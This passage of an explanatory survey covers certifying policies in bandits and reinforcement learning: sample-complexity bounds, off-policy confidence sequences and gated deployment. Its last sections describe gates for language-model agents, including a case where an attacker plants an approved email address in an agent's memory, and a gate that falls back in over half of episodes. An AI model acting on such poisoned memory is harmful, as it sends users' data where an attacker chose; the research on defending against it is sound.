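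A negative $\beta$ gives more weight to bad outcomes and a positive $\beta$ to good ones. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $V$ becomes the ordinary expected return. With $\beta = -0.5$, a policy that gives every patient 8 points is still worth 8, but one that gives 10 points to four patients in five and 0 to the rest is worth only about 3.2.

The logarithm gets in the way of the usual backward recursion, so the algorithm, Entropic-BPI, works with $Z = e^{\beta V}$ instead. It follows the pattern of BPI-UCBVI and computes an upper bound $\overline Z$ for the best policy and a certificate $G$. For positive $\beta$, the certificate bounds $Z^\star - Z^\pi$, where $Z^\star$ belongs to the best policy and $Z^\pi$ to the current one. The user, however, has set a tolerance for the difference in $V$, which is

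$$V^\star - V^\pi = \frac1\beta\ln\left(1+\frac{Z^\star-Z^\pi}{Z^\pi}\right)$$

So the certificate has to be small *relative to* $Z^\pi$. The agent doesn't know $Z^\pi$, but it knows that it is at least $\overline Z - G$. Putting this into the formula gives the stopping rule

$$G \le \left(1-e^{-\beta\epsilon}\right)\overline Z$$

For $\beta = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the agent stops when the certificate is at most 9.5 percent of the upper bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the entropic value of the policy it returns is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. A cautious clinic would want the version of the rule for negative $\beta$, which gives the same guarantee.

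This certificate can require far more episodes than an ordinary one, because rare outcomes can dominate the average of $e^{\beta R}$ and the agent has to see them often enough to estimate it. Essakine and Vernade prove that the number of episodes must grow exponentially with $|\beta|$ times the largest total reward that an episode can yield, and that Entropic-BPI achieves this rate for small tolerances, up to logarithms. In the clinic, where that total is at most 10, the main factor in their bound is about 6 times its risk-neutral size at $|\beta| = 0.5$, 220 times at $|\beta| = 1$ and 1.2 million times at $|\beta| = 2$. A doctor who wants protection against bad outcomes can therefore get this certificate in a practical number of episodes only if the protection is mild.

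Essakine and Vernade ran Entropic-BPI until it stopped, on a problem with eight states and two actions. One action advances one step along a safe path, and the other takes a risky shortcut that may end in failure. The tolerance was 0.2 and $\delta$ was 0.1. They first raised $\beta$ from 2.5 to 4.5 with episodes of 7 steps, then lengthened the episodes from 5 to 17 steps with $\beta$ at 0.5. They averaged 15 runs for each setting. The stopping time grew roughly exponentially in both cases, as the theory predicts. All runs used a positive $\beta$, so they tested a risk-seeking agent.

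## Why proving a policy good can cost more than finding it

Tighter formulas would let BPI-UCBVI stop sooner, but even with the tightest possible formula, an agent may already have an excellent policy and still need many more episodes to show that no other policy is much better.

Slot machines are the simplest case. Suppose there are 1,000 arms, and 50 of them are good, meaning that their average payout is within the tolerance of the best arm's. A player who picks 59 arms at random has a better than 95 percent chance of including a good one. Telling which of the 59 is good takes some pulls, but the player can ignore the other 941. To *prove* that the chosen arm is good, the player has to pull each of the 941 at least once, because any of them might pay far more than everything tried so far. (The only exception is a chosen arm that already pays close to the most that any arm could.)

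Katz-Samuels and Jamieson (2019), in *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms*, call the number of pulls needed to find a good arm the *unverifiable* sample complexity, and the number needed to find one and prove that it is good the *verifiable* sample complexity.

### Finding and certifying a good arm

The verifiable version is the usual PAC requirement. The agent has to stop by itself at some time $\tau$, and the arm $\hat S_\tau$ that it then returns must satisfy

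$$\mathbb{P}\left(\mu_{\hat S_\tau} \ge \max_i \mu_i - \epsilon\right) \ge 1-\delta$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average payout of arm $i$. In the unverifiable version, which Katz-Samuels and Jamieson call *SimplePAC*, the agent never stops. It names an arm after every pull, and from some time $\tau$ onwards all the arms it names must be good:

$$\mathbb{P}\left(\mu_{\hat S_t} \ge \max_i \mu_i - \epsilon \ \text{ for every } t \ge \tau\right) \ge 1-\delta$$

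This second $\tau$ exists only in the analysis. It depends on the unknown payouts, so neither the agent nor the user can tell when it has passed.

Number the $n$ arms from best to worst, let $m$ of them be good, and suppose payouts are normally distributed with variance 1. By a result of Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, any agent that meets the verifiable requirement needs on average at least

$$\frac12\ln\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}\left(\frac{m-1}{\epsilon^2} + \sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\frac{1}{(\mu_1-\mu_i)^2}\right)$$

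pulls. For the unverifiable requirement, Katz-Samuels and Jamieson prove a lower bound of the order of

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\frac{1}{(\mu_1-\mu_i)^2}$$

apart from a small correction. They average over random orderings of the arms, so that an agent can't do well by always naming an arm that happens to be the right one.

The number of good arms has opposite effects on the two costs. Take 1,000 arms and a tolerance of 0.1, and let the good arms tie for best while all others pay 0.5 less. Without constants and logarithms, the costs are:

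| | 10 good arms | 500 good arms |
|---|---|---|
| Pulls to find a good arm | 400 | 8 |
| Pulls to find and certify one | 4,860 | 51,900 |

When many arms tie for best instead of one, finding a best arm takes a fiftieth as many pulls, but certifying it takes more than ten times as many. Ruling out an arm whose average reward is 0.5 below the best takes about four pulls. An arm that ties for best takes about 100, because the agent must check that this arm isn't more than 0.1 better than the one it returns.

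Katz-Samuels and Jamieson's algorithm doesn't need to know $m$. It draws random subsets of 2, 4, 8 and more arms, starts sampling from the larger ones later, and alternates between subsets, choosing arms optimistically within each. After every pull it recommends the arm with the highest lower confidence bound in any subset. A subset much larger than $n/m$ can be worth sampling because it may contain an outstanding arm, which is easier to recognise than one that is only just good enough.

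A simulation compared the new algorithm with LUCB, a standard algorithm for the verifiable problem, using data from a *New Yorker* cartoon caption contest. Each of the 9,061 captions was an arm, and its payout was the share of readers who had rated it at least somewhat funny. Over three million simulated pulls, the new algorithm settled on good captions several orders of magnitude sooner than LUCB for a wide range of tolerances. LUCB needed several million pulls to certify a caption at a tolerance of about 0.32, meaning that its payout could be about 32 percentage points below the best caption's. The real contest collected about 155 ratings per caption, or 1.4 million in total, too few for even this weak certificate. The simulation used a shortcut that discards some subsets early, which the proof of the algorithm's speed doesn't cover.

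In some problems, the number of pulls needed to find a good arm hardly depends on the number of arms. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (Zhao, Stephens and colleagues, 2023) studies lists in which the $i$-th best arm falls short of the best by $(i/n)^\alpha$ with $\alpha > 1/2$, a pattern that fits the top captions of another contest. It uses Sequential Halving, which divides the available pulls equally among several rounds and drops the worse half of the arms after each round. This method finds a good arm after about $\ln(1/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ pulls, up to constants and logarithms, when run on random subsets of growing size. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is about 300 pulls for either a thousand arms or a million, because the share of good arms stays the same as the list grows. A certificate for the million-arm list would still take at least a million pulls.

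### Flat functions

The same conflict appears without any randomness. In black-box optimisation, an algorithm looks for the highest value of a function $f$ that it can only evaluate one point at a time. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, assume that $f$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, for a known $L$. After each evaluation, the algorithm recommends a point $x_n^\star$ and reports an *error certificate* $\xi_n$ with

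$$\max f - f(x_n^\star) \le \xi_n$$

The inequality must hold for every function that respects $L$. There is no failure probability, because the evaluations contain no noise. One motivating example comes from nuclear engineering, where higher values of a simulated quantity mean more danger and a safety authority may want a guaranteed bound on the worst case.

If $f$ is constant, the first point the algorithm recommends is optimal, so finding the maximum takes one evaluation. Certifying it takes about $(L/\epsilon)^d$ evaluations in $d$ dimensions, because a bump of height $\epsilon$ can be as narrow as $\epsilon/L$, and the algorithm has to check a grid with roughly that spacing to rule one out. With $L = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $d = 3$, that is about 1,000 evaluations.

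For a general function on a domain $\mathcal{X}$, Bachoc and colleagues prove that the best possible number of evaluations is proportional, up to a logarithm, to

$$\int_{\mathcal{X}} \frac{dx}{\left(\max f - f(x) + \epsilon\right)^d}$$

At a point whose value is 0.5 below the maximum, a hidden bump would have to rise by more than $0.5 + \epsilon$ to matter. A bump that high is wide, so a few scattered evaluations are enough to rule it out. Where $f$ is close to its maximum, even a small bump matters, so the evaluations have to be dense. On the unit cube in three dimensions with $\epsilon = 0.1$, the integral is 1,000 for the constant function. For a function with a single peak in one corner that falls by 0.5 per unit of distance (measured as the largest difference in any coordinate), it is about 15. The constants in the theorem are large, so these numbers are useful only for comparing the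 two functions.

The c.DOO algorithm achieves this number of evaluations. It divides the domain into cells and computes an upper bound on $f$ in each one by adding the value at the cell's centre to the most that $f$ could rise between the centre and the edge. It keeps splitting the cell with the highest upper bound. As in ORLC, the certificate is an upper bound minus a lower bound, in this case the highest cell's bound minus the best value found so far.

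The lower bound applies even to an algorithm designed with full knowledge of $f$. Such an algorithm could recommend the highest point immediately, but its certificate must also hold for every other function that agrees with the evaluations so far, and only more evaluations can rule those functions out.

However, a stronger assumption can reduce the number of evaluations needed. Suppose $f(x) = L\lVert x\rVert$ on a ball of radius 1, and the algorithm is given the exact slope $L$. It evaluates the centre and finds 0, so no point in the ball can have a value above $L$. A second evaluation at the edge gives exactly $L$, which proves that $L$ is the maximum. If the algorithm had only a looser bound on the slope, the integral would again determine how many evaluations it needed. Bachoc and colleagues regard the exact case as a theoretical curiosity, since nobody who needs to explore an unknown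 function would know its steepest slope exactly.

### Ruling out alternatives while earning reward

An agent that only wants low regret also has to collect proof. Graves and Lai showed in 1997 how much this costs. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of problems that the agent might face and $M^\star$ the true one. If the agent's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$ on every problem in $\mathcal{M}$, then on $M^\star$ it must eventually be at least about $g \ln T$, where

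$$g = \min_{\eta \ge 0}\ \sum_\pi \eta_\pi\,\Delta(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_\pi \eta_\pi\, \mathrm{KL}\left(M^\star(\pi)\,\|\,M'(\pi)\right) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } M'$$

Here $\eta_\pi$ is how often the agent uses policy $\pi$, in units of $\ln T$, and $\Delta(\pi)$ is that policy's gap. Each alternative $M'$ is a problem in $\mathcal{M}$ for which the best policy of $M^\star$ is not the best. The KL divergence measures how much one use of $\pi$ helps distinguish $M^\star$ from $M'$. So $g$ is the least reward the agent must lose to gather enough evidence to rule out every alternative. Wagenmaker and Foster (2023), in *Instance-Optimality in Interactive Decision Making*, describe this as the loss needed to certify the best decision. An agent that never reports a certificate still loses this reward, because with less evidence it would do badly on one of the alternatives.

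The value of $g$ is calculated as if the agent already knows which policies provide the evidence with the least lost reward. Wagenmaker and Foster's example can be restated as a clinic with several drugs and $N$ laboratory tests, each of which takes up a visit and earns no reward. One test names the best drug at least nine times out of ten, and the others name a drug at random. A doctor who knows which test works needs to use it only a few times, however many drugs there are. An agent that doesn't know has to search among the tests, which takes on the order of $N$ visits that $g$ doesn't include.

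Wagenmaker and Foster introduce the *Allocation-Estimation Coefficient* to measure the missing part. For a current guess $\overline M$ about the problem, it is

$$\min_{\lambda,\,\omega}\ \max_{M}\ \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\omega}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\overline M(\pi)\,\|\,M(\pi)\right)\right]}$$

where $\lambda$ is a plan for how often to use each policy, $\omega$ is a way of exploring, and the maximum runs over all problems for which $\lambda$ would *not* be a nearly optimal way to gather the proof. The coefficient is roughly the number of exploratory rounds that an agent needs before it can trust its plan. In the example with the tests, it is of order $N$ when $N$ is large enough.

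Their algorithm has regret at most $(1+\epsilon)\,g\ln T$ plus smaller terms that depend mainly on this coefficient. For tabular problems, the coefficient is polynomial in the number of states, actions and steps, whereas earlier algorithms reached the optimal rate only after a number of rounds doubly exponential in the number of states. They also prove a partial converse, that an algorithm that keeps its regret within twice the optimal rate on every problem cannot reliably learn a nearly optimal plan until $\ln T$ is about as large as a restricted version of the coefficient.

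### Problems with no stopping rule

For some problems, the agent never obtains a proof that its policy is good. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, study tasks that continue indefinitely rather than being divided into episodes, where the main measure of a policy is its average reward per step. Two policies can have the same average even if one collects more reward early on, so a finer standard uses early rewards to break ties.

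In the opening example, policy A earns 2 per step in the long run and policy B earns $2+\theta$, where $\theta$ is small and unknown. A also has the better start. B is best if $\theta$ is positive, and A is best if it is negative. If $\theta$ is exactly zero, A is the only best policy by the finer standard, but no finite amount of data can distinguish zero from a small enough positive number.

An agent can still learn to name the right policy by treating the two averages as tied, and naming A, until the data rule out a tie. If $\theta$ is positive, the agent eventually detects this and switches to B. Boone and Tuynman's algorithm HOPE works this way, with a margin for ties that shrinks like $t^{-1/4}$ after $t$ steps. Its probability of naming a wrong policy falls to zero on every problem in which each state can be reached from every other. When $\theta = 0$, it names A more and more reliably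 but can never confirm that A is right.

Boone and Tuynman show that a learner with vanishing error can have a stopping rule that ends in finite time with error probability at most $\delta$ if and only if the problem has a single Bellman optimal policy. A policy is Bellman optimal if, in every state, no other action beats the one it chooses, counting both the immediate reward and the expected value of the next state. If there are two such policies, an arbitrarily small change in the rewards and transitions can make either of them the only best policy, so the data never rule out either one. A single Bellman optimal policy stays the best under all small enough changes, so HOPE can stop once every model consistent with its data has the same Bellman optimal policy.

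These results concern exactly optimal policies, like the one PIPS searches for. Boone and Tuynman are more hopeful about near-optimal targets, for which either policy is acceptable when $\theta$ is close enough to zero.

### Whether to do without the certificate

Katz-Samuels and Jamieson conclude that algorithms for adaptive data collection should be designed for low unverifiable complexity. This is reasonable if the budget is fixed. A magazine that can collect only 100,000 ratings can't wait for the several million a certificate requires, so it will print whichever caption the algorithm returns at the end. A mediocre caption also does little harm. Zhao and colleagues similarly argue that many applications, including some biological experiments, have too few samples for a certificate to be meaningful.

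The argument is much weaker if somebody has to decide when to stop or whether to act, because a SimplePAC guarantee doesn't show whether the algorithm has found a good arm yet. After 10,000 pulls, the caption that the algorithm picks is probably good if 500 captions are within the tolerance, but it may be poor if only one is, and the user doesn't know how many there are. To be safe, they would have to assume there is only one good caption, and then finding it also takes a number of pulls proportional to $n$. The doctor deciding about patient 620 has the same difficulty.

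An agent can find a good policy early and still report certificates. ORLC computes its certificate from data it already has, and a user can act while that certificate is still large. But finding a good policy and lowering the certificate compete for new data. Pulls within a promising subset improve the recommendation but don't lower the upper bounds of the arms outside it.

Katz-Samuels and Jamieson acknowledge that it is "not clear when to stop" a SimplePAC algorithm, and they propose running their subset algorithm alongside LUCB, which produces a proof. In each round, the agent makes one pull for each algorithm. It recommends the subset algorithm's arm until the LUCB proof is complete, then stops and returns whichever algorithm's arm has the higher lower bound. The user gets a good recommendation early and a certificate later, with about twice as many pulls as LUCB alone, or fewer if the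 two algorithms share their data. In a clinic, though, running LUCB means giving patients every untested treatment, which may be dangerous.

### Cheaper things to prove

An untried arm prevents certification only because the certificate compares the chosen arm with the best one. A fixed threshold $\theta$ removes that comparison. Jourdan and Réda (2023), in *An Anytime Algorithm for Good Arm Identification*, give the lower bound for this problem with normally distributed payouts of variance 1. As $\delta$ approaches zero, the expected number of pulls is at least $\ln(1/\delta)$ times

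$$2\min_{a\,:\,\mu_a \ge \theta}\frac{1}{(\mu_a-\theta)^2} \quad\text{if some arm reaches } \theta, \qquad 2\sum_{a}\frac{1}{(\mu_a-\theta)^2} \quad\text{if none does}$$

If the best of 1,000 arms is 0.5 above the threshold, the factor is 8, though the agent still has to find that arm. If all 1,000 are 0.1 below the threshold, the factor is 200,000, because the agent has to show that every arm falls short, as with BEE-GPI.

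Jourdan and Réda's algorithm chooses which arm to pull without needing a budget or a failure probability. While some arm's observed average is above the threshold, it pulls the arm with the strongest evidence of being good. Otherwise, it pulls the one with the weakest evidence of being bad. It can give a recommendation at any time, so an experimenter can stop early or continue if more money arrives.

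Another option is to compare the chosen arm with the top 5 percent of arms. The 59 random arms at the start of this section include at least one from the top 5 percent with 95 percent probability, regardless of the arms' rewards or how many arms there are. An agent that then finds the best of the 59 to within a small margin has shown that its choice is about as good as an arm in the top 5 percent, and the number of trials it needs doesn't grow with the total number of arms. The certificate doesn't rule out a much better arm among those not sampled.

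A user may also only want to know how well the best policy performs. Kong, Valiant and Brunskill (2019), in *Sublinear Optimal Policy Value Estimation in Contextual Bandits*, show that an agent can sometimes estimate this long before it can find the policy. They consider single-visit problems in which a patient has $d$ features $x$, and drug $a$ has an average reward of $\beta_a\cdot x + b_a$ with unknown weights $\beta_a$. The best policy gives each patient the drug with the highest average reward for them, so its return is

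$$\rho^\star = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_a\,(\beta_a\cdot x + b_a)\right]$$

Learning the policy requires all the weights, of which there are 30,000 for three drugs and 10,000 features. But if the features are normally distributed, so are the drugs' average rewards for a random patient, and their joint distribution depends only on the three constants $b_a$ and the six products $\beta_a\cdot\beta_{a'}$.

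The agent estimates the products from pairs of patients. Suppose the features are independent with variance 1, and the agent has subtracted $b_a$ from the rewards. For two patients $i$ and $j$ who received the same drug, with rewards $y_i$ and $y_j$, $y_i y_j\,(x_i\cdot x_j)$ equals $\beta_a\cdot\beta_a$ on average. A single pair gives a very noisy estimate, but 100 patients form 4,950 pairs to average over. The number of patients needed therefore grows with $\sqrt d$ rather than $d$, which in the example means a factor of 100 rather than 10,000.

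Kong and colleagues tested the method on a dataset of joke ratings, where a policy chooses one of ten jokes for each user based on 2,000 features. The best linear policy scores 2.98 on a scale from 0 to 5, and 500 users were enough to estimate that score to within about 0.1. A second test involved choosing the most effective of five concentrations of a chemical that inhibits cancer cells. The estimate was accurate after about 500 samples per concentration, while LinUCB, a standard learning algorithm, had still not found a good policy after 20,000 rounds. This comparison overstates how hard learning was, because always choosing the highest concentration was nearly optimal.

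Such an estimate can supply the upper bound for a certificate. If the best joke policy scores at most 3.08, and a separate test shows that some fixed policy scores at least 2.80, that policy is within 0.28 of the best.

Whether estimating the best policy's value takes fewer samples than finding the policy depends on the structure of the problem. Lee, Kong and colleagues (2023) prove in *Estimating Optimal Policy Value in General Linear Contextual Bandits* that with $K$ unrelated arms, estimating the best payout takes on the order of $K/\epsilon^2$ pulls, as many as finding the best arm. In linear problems, they achieve the $\sqrt d$ rate for a much wider range of feature distributions, but the number of samples grows exponentially with $1/\epsilon$. Their practical alternative estimates an upper bound on $\rho^\star$ with about $\sqrt d/\epsilon^2$ samples. The bound is exact for normally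 distributed features and otherwise at most about $\sqrt{\ln K}$ times too high. It is valid only up to an unspecified constant, so a user can't use it directly in a certificate.

Lee and colleagues give a test of whether a costly new set of treatments is worth trying. They assume that the same $d$ weights determine the rewards of the old and new treatments, so the agent can learn about the new ones from patients who received only the old ones. With $n$ patients and enough additional records of patients' features, the test can detect an improvement of about $d^{1/4}/\sqrt n$, while estimating the weights directly can detect only an improvement of about $\sqrt{d/n}$. For 10,000 features and 1,000 patients, these thresholds are 0.32 and 3.2, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A negative result then rules out a large improvement from treatments that nobody has received. If the new treatments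 don't follow the same weights, the test can miss one that is far better.

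## Deciding whether to run or replace a policy

A certificate can also guide decisions while the agent is still learning, or when someone wants to replace a policy already in use. The usual tool is a *deployment gate*, a rule that lets a policy run only if its certified performance meets a threshold. Otherwise the case goes to a person or a fallback policy. Steier recommends the simplest version, which is to collect more data until the certificate is below the tolerance and only then deploy the policy.

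### A gate before each episode

Suppose the clinic's doctors average 6.5 points per patient without the agent, and the agent reports $[6.8, 9.7]$ for the next patient. The optimality certificate is 2.9, so a gate with a tolerance of one point sends this patient to a doctor. But the lower end of the interval is above 6.5, so the agent's policy is the better choice. If the clinic only wants the better of its two options, the gate should compare the lower end with the fallback's return and ignore the width.

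The harm from false alarms also depends on the quality of the fallback. In the simulation where a user steps in whenever the certificate exceeds 0.2, the agent's true gap was 0.2 or less in more than half of the alarms. If the person who takes over falls 0.3 short of the best policy, stepping in on any of these false alarms makes the expected outcome worse.

A gate can also stop the agent from learning. Before the first patient, the agent's interval is $[0, 10]$, so any useful threshold blocks it. If the agent learns only from patients it treats itself, the interval never narrows and the gate never opens. The same can happen later with a rare group. Patient 621, whose kidney disease the agent had seen three times, got a certificate of 6. If a doctor treats every patient with that disease, the next one will get much the same certificate. An IPOC bound doesn't prevent this, because it assumes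 that the agent runs its policy in every episode.

The agent could also learn from the doctors' patients. ORLC's counts are equally good whoever chose the drug, provided the doctors used only the recorded state to choose it, since otherwise there may be hidden confounding. But if the doctors always prescribe drug 1, the agent learns nothing about drugs 2 and 3, so their upper values stay high and keep the optimality certificate large. Giving the customer a discount, one of the interventions Dann and colleagues suggest, avoids this problem because the agent still runs its policy and collects the data.

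The best evidence that certificates work as an alarm is a simulation of a sudden shift in the mix of contexts, such as when an outage leads many customers in one region to contact a call centre. But the correlation of 0.94 between certificates and true gaps shows only that the two rise and fall together. A certificate that always equals five times the gap has a correlation of 1 with it, yet a gate that blocks policies with certificates above 0.2 would block every policy with a gap above 0.04.

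Because nobody intervened in that simulation, it doesn't show how many bad episodes a gate would have prevented, how many good ones it would have blocked, or whether the agent would have learned as quickly behind a gate. The shift also affected only features that the agent sees before each episode. If the effects of the actions had changed instead, the agent could not have detected the change from those features.

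### Estimating the return of a policy that hasn't run

Often the clinic already uses one policy, the *incumbent*, and somebody proposes another, the *candidate*. The clinic could try the candidate on half of its patients, but those patients would bear the risk that it is worse. *Off-policy evaluation* instead estimates the candidate's return from data on patients treated under the incumbent.

Take patients who make a single visit. The incumbent chooses at random, giving drug A to 80 percent of them and drug B to 20 percent, and the candidate gives everyone B. Of 100 patients, 20 received B and 14 of these recovered. Each of the 20 represents five patients under the candidate, so its estimated cure rate is $14 \times 5/100 = 0.70$. In general, if the incumbent $h$ gives drug $a$ to a patient with context $x$ with probability $h(a|x)$, and $r$ is the reward, then

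$$\rho(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_h[w\,r], \qquad w = \frac{\pi(a|x)}{h(a|x)}$$

The factor $w$ is the *importance weight*. It is 5 for patients on B and 0 for patients on A, and its average is always 1.

This method needs no model of how the drugs work, only the probabilities with which the incumbent chose them. But if the incumbent never gives B, its records contain no evidence about B. Reweighting therefore fails for a deterministic agent like ORLC. One workaround is to treat all the past episodes as if a single random policy had collected them, but Dann and colleagues note that this biases the estimate because the agent's policies depended on the data.

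Long episodes are another problem because the weight for a whole course of treatment is the product of the weights at each visit. Ten visits with a weight of 5 each give $5^{10}$, or almost ten million, and one such patient would dominate the estimate. Steier therefore also recommends that, before using a policy learned from old records, the user estimate how well those records cover the situations the policy would reach. If coverage is poor, the user should only compute an interval on the policy's return, and wait for more data before deploying it.

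### Betting against the candidate

A clinic will want to check the evidence repeatedly and switch as soon as it is strong enough, so it needs a confidence sequence for the candidate's return. Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, construct one from a betting game. A sceptic starts with 1 dollar and bets that the candidate's return is *not* some value $v$. Patient $t$ changes the sceptic's wealth from $K_{t-1}(v)$ to

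$$K_t(v) = K_{t-1}(v)\,\Big[1 + b_t\,(w_t r_t - v) + c_t\,(w_t - 1)\Big]$$

where $b_t$ and $c_t$ are the bets on this patient. The sceptic may choose them in any way that uses only earlier patients and can't make the wealth negative.

If $v$ is the true return, both terms in parentheses are zero on average and the game is fair. *Ville's inequality* is the general form of the rule about the gambler and the 20 dollars:

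$$\mathbb{P}\left(K_t(v) \ge \frac1\delta \ \text{ for some } t\right) \le \delta$$

Good bets against a false value let the sceptic's wealth keep growing. With $\delta = 0.05$, the confidence sequence consists of all values against which the sceptic's wealth has never reached 20 dollars. The sequence remains valid if the sceptic bets badly, but it is wider.

To compare the candidate with the incumbent, the sceptic bets on $w_t r_t - r_t - v$ instead of $w_t r_t - v$, where $v$ is now a guess at the difference $\rho(\pi) - \rho(h)$. Suppose A cures 50 percent of patients and B cures 70 percent, and the sceptic bets against $v = 0$, which means no difference. The table shows the factor by which each patient multiplies the sceptic's wealth under the best fixed bets for these cure rates.

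| Patient | Bet on rewards only | Bet on rewards and weights |
|---|---|---|
| B, cured | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| B, not cured | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| A, cured | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| A, not cured | 1.00 | 1.09 |

Betting on $w - 1$ helps, even though its average is known to be zero, because patients who aren't cured would otherwise have no effect on the wealth. With this bet, a failure on B counts against the candidate and a failure on A counts in its favour. The wealth then reaches 20 dollars after about 230 patients rather than 540.

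A real sceptic doesn't know the cure rates, so has to learn what to bet as the data arrive. MOPE, an algorithm by Karampatziakis and colleagues, learns the bets with a fast approximation that processed 500,000 observations in 32 seconds. Optimising every bet exactly took more than four hours and gave intervals that were no narrower.

### Gated deployment

Karampatziakis and colleagues use the sequence for *gated deployment*. The incumbent keeps running and collecting data, and the candidate replaces it only when the lower end of the interval for the difference rises above zero. If the upper end falls below zero, the user discards the candidate.

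A test of the gate used images of handwritten digits, where a policy is given an image, names a digit and receives a reward of 1 if it is right. The candidate was right about 94 percent of the time, 17 percentage points more often than the incumbent. With $\delta = 0.01$, the gate detected the improvement after 657 images. An ordinary trial that runs both policies, with a confidence sequence for each, needed 440 images, 220 per policy.

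If the candidate is better, the longer wait under the gate leads to more avoidable mistakes. The incumbent handles all 657 images and makes about 112 such mistakes, whereas in the trial it handles only 220 and makes about 37. If the candidate is worse by the same amount, the trial leads to about 37 avoidable mistakes and the gate to none. Gated deployment is therefore most attractive when many candidates turn out to be worse, or when the harm from a bad one is hard to undo.

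The gate also requires an incumbent that makes some of its choices at random. In the test, each digit had at least a 1 percent chance of being chosen on every image, so about a tenth of the incumbent's answers were random guesses. Based on the published figures, the incumbent would have been right about 84 percent of the time without the guessing, rather than 77 percent. About 7 points of the 17-point gain come from removing the randomness that made the evaluation possible. A clinic would have to decide whether it may assign a tenth of its treatments at random for this purpose.

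A positive result certifies that the candidate beats the incumbent, but not that it is close to the best policy. In the example with drugs A and B, the gate would correctly switch everyone to B even if a drug C that nobody has tried would cure 95 percent of patients. An optimality certificate would stay large because of C, but the interval for the difference between A and B doesn't depend on C.

*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to incumbents that are still learning and removes the need for a known limit on the weights. In the paper's example, most patients have a one in five chance of a new treatment, but a small high-risk group has a chance of one in a thousand. Most weights are therefore 5 but the largest is 1,000, so an interval that scales with the largest weight is needlessly wide. The paper's interval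 depends instead on how much the weighted rewards actually vary. The method still requires the incumbent to choose at random.

If the contexts drift over time, the confidence sequence covers the candidate's *average* return so far. A candidate that was much better in the first year and slightly worse in the second can pass a gate based on that average even though it is now the wrong choice.

### Certified updates to learned programs

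*Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Liu and Xiong, 2026) applies a gate to every update of an orchestrator, a policy that manages a team of language models. The orchestrator repeatedly chooses which worker to call next, such as a planner or a checker, and which earlier outputs that worker may read, until it stops. Its return is the accuracy of the final answer minus a penalty for the text the workers process.

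Their method, IAPO, limits the growth of the importance weights by restricting each update to multiplying the probability of any choice by a factor between $1-\eta$ and $1+\eta$. Over five choices, no weight can exceed $(1+\eta)^5$, which is about 3 for $\eta = 0.25$ and 32 for $\eta = 1$. In the experiments with language models, IAPO fits one candidate for each of three step sizes, using 6,400 episodes, and adds three candidates that move further from the current policy. It then runs the *current* policy on 8,000 fresh episodes and computes a lower bound on each candidate's gain, with a total failure probability of 0.05. The candidate with the highest lower bound replaces the current policy if that bound is positive; otherwise, the current policy stays.

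Like Chen and Zhang's replay episodes, the fresh episodes matter because the candidates don't depend on them. With several rounds of updates, round $k$ gets a failure probability of $\delta/2^k$, so the total across all rounds is at most $\delta$.

Liu and Xiong checked the gate on three small tasks where they could compute the true gain exactly. In 6,000 validation runs, the gate never accepted a harmful update. The tightness of the bound strongly affected which updates it accepted. On one task, a lower bound based on single choices and pairs of choices led to a gain of 0.087, and adding a second bound based on the full importance weights raised it to 0.356.

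In the experiments with real language models, the certificate proves only an improvement over the starting orchestrator, which chooses uniformly at random and is easy to beat. IAPO reached higher test accuracy than fifteen published systems on three of five benchmarks and about the same as the strongest on the other two, but the certificate doesn't cover those comparisons.

Policies are easier to evaluate in stock control. In *InvEvolve*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) train a language model to write ordering rules for a warehouse as short, readable programs. If the warehouse has recorded all past demand, including from customers who left without buying, that demand can be replayed under any rule to calculate the cost. This works without importance weights, even if the old rule was deterministic.

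At each update, the manager names a reference rule. InvEvolve first replays the standard rules and the rule from the previous period, and takes the strongest one it can certify against the reference. It then looks for a better rule among the model's proposals. If it can't certify any rule, the reference rule runs. InvEvolve had a win rate against five standard rules of 83 percent on simulated data and 67 percent on real retail data.

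The guarantee depends on performance in the replay carrying over to the next period, the confidence intervals remaining valid even though the search adapts to earlier results, and the model having a real chance of proposing a good rule. The first condition is the most doubtful because InvEvolve is meant for demand that changes over time, and what a rule would have cost last winter, even if calculated perfectly, may not predict how it will do in summer.

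### Actions based on uncertain memory

Language-model agents that delete files or send messages need a check that can block individual actions. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) describes an agent that wants to clear a folder and email a completion note. According to its memory, the folder is disposable and the address is approved. But the folder may have become shared storage since the memory was stored, or an attacker may have planted the address.

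SafeCommit lists such possibilities, called *worlds*, and scores each by how badly it fits the evidence. It uses earlier cases in which the true world is known to set a cutoff, so that the worlds below it include the true one with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The agent may act only if the action is safe in *every* remaining world. It can therefore take an unsafe action only if the true world is not among them, which has a probability of at most $\alpha$. If no action passes, SafeCommit looks for an easy check, or *probe*, that could eliminate the worlds in which an action would be unsafe. For the folder, it might look up the owner. If there is still no action that passes, the agent defers, asks a person or gives up.

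Akewar and Ranjan tested the rule in a simulator with $\alpha = 0.05$:

| Rule | Unsafe actions | Fell back | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the most plausible world | 41.2% | 0% | 58.8% |
| SafeCommit without probes | 2.5% | 52.8% | 44.7% |
| SafeCommit, at most one probe | 2.6% | 2.4% | 95.1% |
| SafeCommit, at most two probes | 2.6% | 0% | 97.4% |

Without probes, the gate is safe mainly because it refuses more than half the time. One probe removes almost all of these refusals and barely changes the unsafe rate. The simulator makes this easy because each case has three to six worlds and the probes are never wrong.

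The percentages of unsafe actions are out of all episodes, including those in which the agent did nothing. Without probes, the agent acted in only 47.2 percent of episodes, so 5.3 percent of the actions it took were unsafe, slightly more than the 5 percent target. This doesn't violate the guarantee, but a user would be wrong to read "5 percent" as the risk of an approved action.

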